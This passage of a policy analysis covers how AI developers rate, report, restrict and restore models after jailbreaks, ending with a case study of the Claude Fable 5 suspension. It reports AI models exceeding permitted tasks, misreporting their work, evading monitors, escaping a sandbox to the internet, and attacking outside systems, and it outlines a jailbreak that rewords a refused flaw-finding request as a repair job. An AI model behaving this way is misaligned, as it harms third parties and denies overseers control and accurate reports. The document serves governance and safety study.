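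OpenAI acknowledges that the safety cases slow down its releases, and they are still unfinished. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published seven weeks earlier, called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI has shown that it will use its power to stop work. IT Home reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model in training exploited a configuration flaw on 20 September to get limited internet access. The halt was costly, but it interrupted only research. Withdrawing a public model that customers pay for would meet much more resistance.

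The reviews determine whether a model may advance to the next stage, but people often find jailbreaks after the last review. OpenAI would then need a rule for moving a model back from external to internal use, and a named person who can order the move. Under the Preparedness Framework, that decision would presumably fall to the company's leadership.

### Speed and independence

The product team can usually act fastest because it knows how to switch off a feature and which customers depend on it. But it has the most to lose from a restriction, and its managers may have promised those customers uninterrupted service. A safety team has less of a conflict of interest and is better at judging what an attack lets people do, although it still reports to the same chief executive. The board is the most independent of the three but the slowest to act.

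According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, and not its profits, when they make decisions about safety and security. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained this commitment, among other concessions, when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. This unusual obligation is a good reason to give the board a say in restoring a model. But directors have other jobs, and it would be unrealistic to expect a committee to read technical evidence and vote within an hour.

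A simple calculation shows what a company should do while it waits for a slower decision-maker. Let $q$ be the probability that the attack is as serious as it looks, $h$ the expected harm per hour if it is, and $c$ the cost per hour of restricting the model. If the decision takes $T$ hours, restricting the model in the meantime costs $cT$ and prevents an expected harm of $qhT$. The company should restrict it if

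$$qhT > cT \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad qh > c$$

The time the board needs to decide does not affect whether the company should restrict the model in the meantime, because the expected harm and the cost of a restriction both grow in proportion to the wait. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the attack is serious, a serious attack would do \$1 million of harm an hour, and a restriction costs \$50,000 an hour. The expected harm is \$100,000 an hour, so the company should restrict the model first, whether the board needs one hour or 24. A longer wait does increase the expected net loss from leaving the model running, from \$50,000 after an hour to \$1.2 million after a day.

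These figures are invented, and a real company would know $q$ and $h$ only roughly. The calculation also ignores delayed harm from anything an attacker obtained before the restriction. It still supports giving someone on call temporary power to restrict deployment, and leaving the decision about any longer restriction to people with more independence. Faster decisions can also save more time than faster systems. If managers debate for four hours before ordering a stop, and the system then takes 35 seconds to carry it out, the system accounts for about 0.2% of the delay.

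Outside experts who already know a company's systems could provide independence without the delay of a board meeting. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they get access to internal models, monitoring systems and staff. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developers. The four organisations' task is to assess and publish, and the announced work concentrates on how models behave, not on jailbreaks by users. OpenAI would have to extend the agreements before any of them could help rate an attack at short notice.

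Industry leaders also disagree about whether someone outside the company should have the power to restrict a model's deployment. TechCentral describes a July 2026 proposal by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that AI companies would fund and the US government would back. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the body would manage the repair of flaws found later. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, prefers a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models.

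An industry-funded body would probably have more technical staff who could respond quickly, but unlike an agency, it couldn't force a company to comply as long as participation was voluntary. Neither plan would take away the government's export-control powers, which it used against Fable 5 in June. A developer's incident plan therefore has to allow for an outside order arriving before its own staff have finished the rating.

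### Developer, cloud host, business customer and finder

The developer controls the model and its safeguards, so only the developer can fix a jailbreak for everyone. But the developer may not be able to see or stop everything attackers do with the model.

Cloud hosts such as Amazon and Microsoft sell access to some developers' models through their own platforms. A host can suspend an account and, depending on the contract, may hold usage records that the developer can't read. If the developer searches only its own logs, it could miss an attacker who came through the host. Before an incident, the developer and the host should agree on who will search those records, how quickly, and whether a restriction on the developer's own service also applies on the host's platform.

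A business customer controls what the model can reach inside its own systems, so it can revoke a password or disconnect a tool within minutes, without waiting for a repair. This is especially important in a prompt injection, where the attacker exploits access that the customer granted. Neither the customer nor the vendor can reconstruct the incident alone, because each holds part of the evidence. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga explains that the vendor keeps the record of a hosted agent's steps, while the customer holds the logs of its own cloud, identity and data systems.

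A customer may have no right to the vendor's help in investigating an attack. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that contracts with AI vendors may not mention such cooperation. A business that connects a model to important systems should ask for that right before it signs, along with a deadline for the vendor to tell it about an attack.

The finder should report the attack privately and not use it beyond what the test requires. The finder doesn't set the severity or decide on a restriction, but can challenge a low rating. One company can have several of these roles. For example, Amazon sells Claude models through its cloud service and is helping Anthropic develop the severity scale, and its researchers reported the jailbreak of Fable 5 that preceded the suspension. The incident owner should record such overlaps, because a business partner's interests may affect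 how it presents an attack it has found.

### What the law requires developers to report

The main legal duties fall on developers. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, for instance, buying an ordinary AI application doesn't by itself make a business subject to that law's developer requirements.

| Rules | Authority | Usual deadline | Deadline in urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
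| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | An office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

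The EU's deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. Companies sign the EU's Code of Practice voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, which itself requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. At OpenAI, an Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the Code and a separate US company with California's law, so one attack could require reports from both.

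A Californian incident report can be short. According to the copy of the statute published by Counsel Stack, it must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report later, so it can file by the deadline even if its investigation is incomplete. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the Office of Emergency Services may review their reports. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without names, which may show how many incidents it reviewed but probably not which company had the most.

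SB 53 fines developers that violate their own safety policies, so OpenAI could be fined if it ignored the incident procedures in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Such a violation would be hard to prove because the framework only summarises the response plan.

The federal requirements are much less definite. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that in October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. According to TechRadar, their definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because it treats the model as having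 followed instructions.

If the federal government adopts binding reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's, the state can accept compliance with them in place of its own. Until then, an incident owner has to meet several reporting deadlines. It is simplest to record the facts once, on discovery, and prepare every notice from that record by the earliest deadline that might apply.

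### Whether a harmless jailbreak counts

Under California's law, a jailbreak that has caused no harm almost certainly doesn't have to be reported. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the law's critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The definition also covers access to or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury. The only category that doesn't require actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke the deception. A user tricking a model into answering a forbidden question doesn't fit any of these categories.

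The threshold for reporting is high even for a jailbreak that causes harm. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or \$1 billion in damage. If a criminal used a jailbroken model to attack a chain of shops and caused \$200 million in losses but no injuries, the developer probably wouldn't have to report the attack. It would not have lost control of the model, and the damage would be far below \$1 billion.

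About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted roughly two and a half days, yet California officials said it fell short of the mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify EU authorities. Since an actual break-in at another company can fall below California's threshold, a researcher's demonstration of an attack can too.

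New York's act also uses the term "critical safety incident" and draws heavily on California's law, so a harmless jailbreak is unlikely to count there either. In the EU, a serious incident likewise involves actual harm or a serious security breach, but a harmless jailbreak could create a different duty. OpenAI has committed to updating the report it must keep on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". A universal jailbreak of a model that OpenAI released only because of its safeguards could easily meet that description, even if nobody has yet misused it.

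These duties in California and the EU depend on what happened, not on a severity score, so the new severity scales don't change them. For example, a developer could rate a jailbreak Critical and not have to report it to California.

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses, which would include at least the most dangerous of these jailbreaks. The argument for this is strong, because a regulator that learns of an attack only after 50 deaths can't help prevent them. But if developers had to report every jailbreak, regulators would have to find the few serious ones among thousands of trivial ones, and developers might stop looking for more. A reasonable compromise would be to require a report only when a jailbreak of a model above a capability threshold gives substantial help that other tools don't. GovAI also suggests trying a safe harbour that would protect companies from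 some legal consequences if they report early and candidly.

That protection matters because a company can be sued over an incident that it didn't have to report. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state is asking for \$2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, which would total \$400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each. The state also wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, and these could cost much more.

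OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The court has not yet tested the allegations, but a company deciding whether to volunteer a report may conclude from the case either that staying silent is dangerous or that anything it admits will end up in a legal complaint.

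### The Medicare notification

OpenAI's agents also got into a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No user had jailbroken the model, so this was a case of a model attacking another system unprompted. It is still the clearest recent example of what happens when nobody outside the company hears about an incident promptly.

OpenAI knew of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. TechRadar puts the notification 84 days after the breach, which would date the breach to 18 June. So the delay had two parts:

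| Period | Shortest possible | Longest possible |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI knew of it | 44 days, if it found out on 1 August | 74 days, if it found out on 31 August |
| From then until it told Australia | 10 days, if it found out on 31 August | 40 days, if it found out on 1 August |

Even in the most favourable case, OpenAI took more than three times the 72 hours that New York will allow. New York's deadline was not yet in force and wouldn't have protected an Australian agency anyway, and the incident may have been too minor for any of the reporting laws. But the agency needed the warning whether or not the law required one, so that it could check its logs, look for altered records and close the weakness. It had to wait at least ten days longer than necessary to start.

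OpenAI may have had reasons to wait. Its staff were investigating many other incidents in August, and a company should confirm that its agents were responsible before telling a government that they were. But OpenAI could have sent a preliminary notice on the first day and said it was still unsure. This task tends to be left undone unless one person is assigned to it, since the investigators want to finish their work and the lawyers want to see the results.

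Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew anything, so a reporting deadline that starts at discovery wouldn't have shortened that part. Other developers have had similar trouble. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip that went unnoticed for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. Legislators who want earlier warnings will also have to require developers to keep adequate logs and search them regularly. Otherwise, a company that monitors its models poorly can meet every deadline because it discovers few incidents.

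## Choosing and lifting a restriction

Whoever has the authority to restrict a model has many choices between leaving it as it is and switching it off. The idea of a graded set of responses goes back to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, where O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, sorted them into five groups:

- limits on who may use the model
- limits on how often they may use it
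- limits on its abilities or features
- limits on what people may use it for
- shutdown

The approach comes from cybersecurity, where responders first contain an incident and then repair its cause. If someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the developer contains the incident by closing the account and repairs the cause by retraining the model so that it no longer helps with such requests. A developer can usually contain an attack long before it can repair the weakness, which is the main reason to restrict a model.

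The tools have become more precise since 2023. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' examples, a developer moves everyone except essential customers to a previous-generation model. Anthropic now does something similar for single requests by having Opus 4.8 answer those that Fable 5's classifiers block. Developers also restrict some models from the day of release, whereas O'Brien and colleagues were mainly concerned with dangers that appear later.

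Governments have become more involved too. O'Brien and colleagues expected developers to inform the authorities about a restriction, but in June 2026 the US government imposed one itself. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

O'Brien and colleagues urged developers to decide beforehand what would trigger a restriction, and *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the advice. This advice has had less effect, and neither of the industry's new severity scales ties a rating to a restriction.

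### Eight responses

The times in this table are rough estimates for a developer that has already built the controls. The order is approximate, since banning one account affects fewer people than removing a feature.

| Response | Speed | Main cost | Effect on legitimate users | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch for misuse | Minutes to hours | Computing power and staff | Almost none | The attacker has the answer before anyone reacts |
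| Block the technique | Days to weeks | Engineers' time | Small | A variation still works |
| Widen what classifiers block | Hours to days | Complaints and lost usage | Many more false positives | A harmful request that looks harmless gets through |
| Send risky requests to a weaker model | Hours, if the older model is still running | Running two models | Worse answers in some subjects | The classifier doesn't recognise the request |
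| Remove a tool or feature | Minutes to hours | Lost sales of that feature | People who rely on it have to stop work | The attacker does the missing step by hand |
| Ban accounts | Minutes | Handling appeals | None, except for people banned by mistake | The attacker opens another account |
| Admit only vetted users | Hours with an existing list, weeks without | Identity checks and lost customers | Everyone else loses access | Someone steals or misuses a vetted account |
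| Withdraw the model | Minutes to hours | All revenue from the model | Everyone loses access | The company hesitates, or attackers use another model |

Monitoring is enough for a jailbreak that gives attackers little or takes many requests to exploit, but it is a poor defence against someone who needs a single answer. When one of OpenAI's research models got onto the internet during training on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A user who wanted one piece of attack code would have had ample time to copy it. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest capping how many requests a user can send per hour, which has the same limitation.

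Blocking the technique has few side effects because harmless requests rarely look like elaborate jailbreaks. But training and testing a new classifier takes time, almost three weeks for Fable 5, so the developer may need a broader restriction in the meantime.

The developer can often restrict a model by widening what its existing classifiers block. Anthropic says it can adjust the size of its safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. When attackers are rare, a wider margin can block far more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose that 1,000 of a million cyber requests a day are malicious, and that a stricter setting raises the share of malicious requests blocked from 90% to 95% and the share of harmless requests blocked from 2% to 5%. Each day it would stop 50 more malicious requests and about 30,000 more harmless ones. Many of the people affected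 will be security staff. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that they were already meeting high refusal rates across the leading models by August.

Sending requests that a classifier flags as risky to a weaker model makes false positives less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer. Risky requests that the classifier misses still go to the stronger model.

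Removing a tool works best when the harm depends on the model acting by itself. A developer could switch off web browsing or long unsupervised tasks and keep ordinary conversation available. A skilled attacker can still copy code from the chat and run it, so this mostly stops novices who need the model to do everything.

Withdrawal is the only response that also stops attacks the developer hasn't understood yet. It also does the most damage, because other companies build products on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on them. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models that were part of many other products. They recommend that developers and customers such as emergency services agree beforehand on a fallback, which might be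 an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

A developer can combine these measures. It might ban the accounts that used a jailbreak, keep full access for a short list of hospitals and switch off long tasks for everyone else.

### When to restrict before there is a repair

The most important condition for restricting a model is that the jailbreak gives attackers a large capability gain, because a restriction achieves little if they can get the same help elsewhere. If the gain is large, the case for restriction is stronger when the jailbreak works for many kinds of attack, because removing one feature won't contain it. The case is stronger still if the technique is public, and strongest if the developer finds evidence in its logs that attackers are using it.

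The time needed for a repair matters in a less obvious way. A slow repair doesn't by itself tip the balance, for the same reason that a slow decision doesn't. But a restriction also has a one-off cost, such as broken products and lost trust. Let $H$ be the expected harm that the restriction prevents per day, $c$ its daily cost, $K$ the one-off cost and $T$ the number of days until the repair. The restriction is worthwhile if

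$$(H-c)\,T > K$$

Suppose a restriction prevents \$100 million of expected harm a day and costs \$10 million a day plus a one-time \$45 million. Its benefits exceed its costs if the repair takes more than half a day. If the repair will take only an hour, the developer does better to leave the model running while finishing it.

A repair that takes months also makes a narrow restriction more attractive than a full withdrawal. Customers may put up with a missing feature for three months, but few would wait that long for the whole model.

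### A break-even calculation

An invented example shows how a developer could decide when to withdraw a model and when to bring it back. Suppose a jailbreak creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each day of an attack that does \$1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \$1\text{ trillion} = \$100\text{ million a day}$$

Suspending the model costs the company and its users \$10 million a day, and we assume for simplicity that it removes the whole risk. If we ignore one-off costs, the developer should suspend the model.

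Engineers then finish a repair that prevents 99% of the harm, leaving \$1 million a day. Continuing the suspension would cost \$10 million a day to prevent \$1 million in harm, so the developer should restore the model.

The weak point is the probability, which nobody can measure. If $p$ is the daily chance of the attack, $L$ the damage and $c$ the daily cost of suspension, suspending the model before the repair is worthwhile if

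$$p > \frac{c}{L} = \frac{\$10\text{ million}}{\$1\text{ trillion}} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

After the repair, only 1% of the risk remains, so $p$ would have to be 100 times as high, or 1 in 1,000, to justify keeping the model offline.

| Daily chance of the attack | Expected harm per day before the repair | After the repair | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | \$1 million | \$10,000 | Leave the model running and repair it |
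| 1 in 100,000 | \$10 million | \$100,000 | Either, until the repair |
| 1 in 10,000 | \$100 million | \$1 million | Suspend, then restore after the repair |
| 1 in 1,000 | \$1 billion | \$10 million | Suspend; after the repair, either |
| 1 in 100 | \$10 billion | \$100 million | Suspend until there is a better repair |

The decision to suspend and later restore is therefore right for any probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so two experts whose estimates differ by a factor of 50 could still agree on what to do.

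They might also disagree about which side of a boundary they are on. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the true figure is 1 in a million and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The average is

$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{92{,}000}$$

The expected harm is then \$10.9 million a day, slightly more than the cost of suspension. So suspension is worthwhile, even though the developer thinks the jailbreak is probably not dangerous enough to justify it.

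In such a close case, the developer gains far more by finding out which estimate is right. Suppose the repair takes ten days, suspending the model throughout costs \$100 million, and leaving it running costs \$109 million in expected harm. If the developer suspends the model for one day to settle the question, the expected total falls to about \$27 million, because nine times out of ten the model can go back online the next morning. A short suspension with a fixed date for a decision can therefore make sense on evidence that wouldn't justify a long one.

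The example also leaves out milder responses. Suppose that limiting access to vetted users costs \$3 million a day and prevents 95% of the harm. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the remaining harm is \$5 million and the total is \$8 million, less than the \$10 million for a full suspension. If it is 1 in 1,000, the total rises to \$53 million, and suspension is much better.

A company that makes this calculation for itself will tend to restrict too little, because it loses revenue during a suspension while others suffer most of the damage from an attack. O'Brien and colleagues add that a cautious company may lose customers to a less cautious one, and suggest regulation or financial incentives to offset this.

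### Vetted users

A developer that already has a list of vetted users can restrict everyone else without cutting off the people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for these defenders. Daybreak Blue gives them OpenAI's general models without the automated systems that screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security research, which refuse far fewer requests. Applicants must prove their identity, sign legal statements and accept monitoring, and since September individuals have also needed a physical security key to log in. Approved users are still not allowed to steal data, deploy malware or run destructive tests, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*.

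The difference between the two levels is large. OpenAI measured how often its models complete advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

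Blue users get almost no extra help with these tasks because the model itself still refuses after OpenAI removes the outer screening. This limits the damage if someone steals a Blue account, but it also frustrates some defenders. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports complaints from security researchers that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use models with published weights and no guardrails.

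The gap remained in November, when OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it rates Critical and offers only to selected Red customers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the model completed 95% of the tasks in one test of remote attacks, while Astra with Blue access refused all of them.

Companies disagree about how many people to admit. In April, OpenAI planned to verify thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Admitting more users equips more defenders but also creates more accounts that attackers could steal. If each account has a 0.1% chance per year of coming under an attacker's control, the chance that at least one does is 4% for 40 accounts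 and over 99% for 5,000. Companies running large programmes therefore have to assume that some users are attackers, and need monitoring that can catch them.

A developer can widen access without creating as many accounts by letting a security company use the model on its customers' behalf. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes an arrangement in which approved partners work within agreed limits and their customers never get access to the model.

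### Astra's staged release

OpenAI applied the same approach to Astra before anyone outside the company had attacked it. In August it voluntarily told the US administration that it was delaying the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the small group of testers with full access to Astra's cyber abilities includes the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name them. Daybreak Blue users were to get access next. Other people could use Astra with stricter safeguards, which OpenAI expected to cause more friction than it wanted in the long run. If a monitor flags Astra as possibly exceeding its instructions, a ChatGPT user may have to review the action before the task continues, while a task running through the API stops.

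Restricting a model before release is less disruptive than doing it afterwards because no customer has yet built anything that depends on the missing abilities. It still has drawbacks, though. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* describes users frustrated by the staggered rollout, and an apology from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

The larger drawback is that a restriction set in advance can stay in place because few people press to lift it. When a company withdraws a popular model, customers complain until it comes back, but a defender who never had Astra's full abilities doesn't know which flaws it would have found. OpenAI's announcement gave no date for the next group's access and no test result that would trigger it, so outsiders can't tell whether the restriction is lasting longer than it should.

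### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September because of the model's own behaviour. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests it went beyond its permitted tasks and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint, OpenAI wants its models to persist with difficult tasks, but a more persistent model may also carry on when it should stop and ask.

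Most of the eight responses would have been little use here, because there was no jailbreak to block or attacker to ban. Vetting users wouldn't have helped much either, because the model could go beyond an honest user's instructions. OpenAI could have removed the tools that let the model act, but the model was designed for long tasks with little supervision and would have lost much of its purpose without them. Holding it back caused comparatively little disruption, since no customer was using it yet.

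Monitoring might have allowed a release, but OpenAI had reason to be careful about relying on it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the earlier GPT-6 Astra found that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. This finding came largely from tests that pushed the model to misbehave, and OpenAI judged Astra better behaved overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The evidence on that last point is mixed. OpenAI built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that let a model attack the surrounding security systems to avoid a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. But the UK AI Security Institute found in its own simulations that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack on a software supplier. Both results can be right, because a model may behave well in one situation and badly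 in another. A developer that wants to release a model it has held back because of its behaviour therefore needs to test it in many different situations, including some that its own staff didn't design.

### What a restriction cannot undo

A developer can restrict only the copies of a model that it controls. When OpenAI delayed a model whose weights it planned to publish in 2025, Sam Altman said, "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Stolen weights can't be pulled back either, so withdrawing the public version after a theft would hurt legitimate users without affecting the thief.

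If a user has already published a working attack, the useful response is to protect the target, for example by fixing the software the attack exploits. CNAS suggests that governments help strengthen the systems attackers are likely to target. Restricting the model can still prevent other users from getting a similar answer.

Attackers may also move to a rival's weaker model. In the earlier example, suspension prevents \$100 million of expected harm a day. If 80% of the attackers could do the same damage with another model, it prevents only \$20 million, which is still worth the \$10 million cost, but above 90% it no longer is. If the developer estimated the probability from how much the jailbreak adds to what other models already allow, it has already accounted for rivals and shouldn't subtract them again.

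Restricting a model can hurt defenders more than attackers if the attackers can use another model. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and OpenAI sent evidence and proposed repairs to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. If OpenAI had withdrawn the model before then and attackers had found the same flaws with another one, Firefox's users would have been worse off. Whoever decides on a restriction should consider the repairs that nobody will make while it lasts.

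### Evidence for restoring access

O'Brien and colleagues want extensive testing before a developer restores a model, ideally with outside auditors and red teams, and an "extremely high bar" if the model has been shown to be capable of catastrophic failure. They don't say what result would clear the bar. For a jailbreak, the developer should be able to show the following:

1. **The original attack fails.** Engineers rerun the exact prompts, with the same tools and types of account as before. They repeat each prompt often enough to catch an attack that works only occasionally.
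2. **Variations fail too.** People who didn't write the repair try to get around it, with at least as much skill and time as the original finder had.
3. **Harmless requests still work.** The developer runs the new safeguard silently on ordinary traffic and counts what it would have blocked. Otherwise a restriction can end on paper while biologists or security staff remain locked out.
4. **Staff have dealt with earlier misuse.** They have searched the logs, closed the accounts involved and warned likely victims.
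5. **The developer can restrict the model again quickly.** Somebody has tested the switch, and monitoring covers the technique.

The break-even example shows how sure the developer has to be. If the repair works, the remaining harm is \$1 million a day, and if it fails completely, it is \$100 million. Let $f$ be the chance of complete failure. Restoring the model is worthwhile if

$$100f + 1(1-f) < 10 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f < \frac{9}{99} \approx 9\%$$

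The developer therefore needs to be at least 91% confident that the repair works. Passing a test on only the original prompts would rarely justify that confidence, because variations of a blocked jailbreak often still work.

The developer also has to measure an attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts, not just the share of malicious requests blocked. If a classifier stops 99% of malicious requests, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of success. In the example, that would leave about \$63 million of expected harm a day, so the model should stay offline. If the system also bans an account after three blocked requests and the attacker can't get another account, the chance of success falls to about 3%, and restoring access becomes reasonable, though neither the classifier nor the ban would be enough alone.

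A restored model should also meet the standard that applied to its original release. OpenAI doesn't deploy a High or Critical model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and it would be odd to accept less from a model whose safeguards have just failed. If the release depended on 1,000 hours of expert testing, twenty testers could repeat it in 50 hours each, a little over a working week.

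The developer can restore access in stages, starting with vetted users and adding larger groups if no new attack appears. OpenAI resumed internal training in a similar way after its two-week pause. It began with smaller work under stricter controls, then restarted its largest run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. It kept holding back some experimental runs. The order was sensible, but OpenAI described the requirements only in general terms, so outsiders can't judge whether the evidence for restarting was good enough.

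Fixing a jailbreak isn't always enough to lift a restriction. Anthropic expects to keep blocking penetration testing and similar work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate. Lifting that restriction requires evidence that the identity checks work, even if the classifier has improved.

Contracts can push a developer to restore a model too early. A developer that has promised customers 99.9% availability may owe them money after less than nine hours offline in a year. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exempting safety emergencies from such promises in advance.

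They also point to vaccine trials as a precedent. If a participant falls ill, the company or an independent safety board can pause the trial. The board investigates and recommends whether to restart, stay stopped, or restart slowly with more testing, and regulators review its advice. The process can be cumbersome. During the pandemic, AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and the United Kingdom to continue one of its trials. A developer that restricts a model on a government's orders may likewise need more than its own evidence to restore it.

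## A worked case: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on a Tuesday. By Friday evening the US government had forced it offline, and it stayed offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic and the government agree on the main dates but still disagree about whether the jailbreak that led to the order was serious.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
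| Soon afterwards | A hacker claims to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic denies it |
| By 12 June | Amazon researchers find a different method, and the government learns of it |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern time | Anthropic receives an export-control directive and withdraws both models for all users |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
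| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

### The first jailbreak claim

The hacker, who goes by Pliny the Liberator, posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the answers and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Pliny's prompts had overcome the model's own refusals, but the separate classifiers were still working. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous material past the classifiers.

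The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, took the opposite view, writing that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Anthropic's denial is more specific, but it rests partly on usage records that only Anthropic can see. Schneier's claim doesn't seem to have caused the suspension.

### Amazon's report

Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, appears to be the only outside expert who has read the Amazon researchers' paper. Anthropic gave it to her and asked for her opinion. She says Anthropic isn't paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes.

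According to Moussouris in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers asked three Claude models to look for security problems in open-source code with known flaws and in new code where they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused. When the researchers reworded the request as an ordinary repair job, the models complied. The researchers then took several more steps by hand to turn the output into scripts that test whether a repair works. Anthropic adds that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

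An attacker might use this because a model has to find a flaw before repairing it, as Kahn (2026) explains in Fortune. Comparing the repaired code with the original would show the attacker where to look, but the attacker would still have to develop a working attack.

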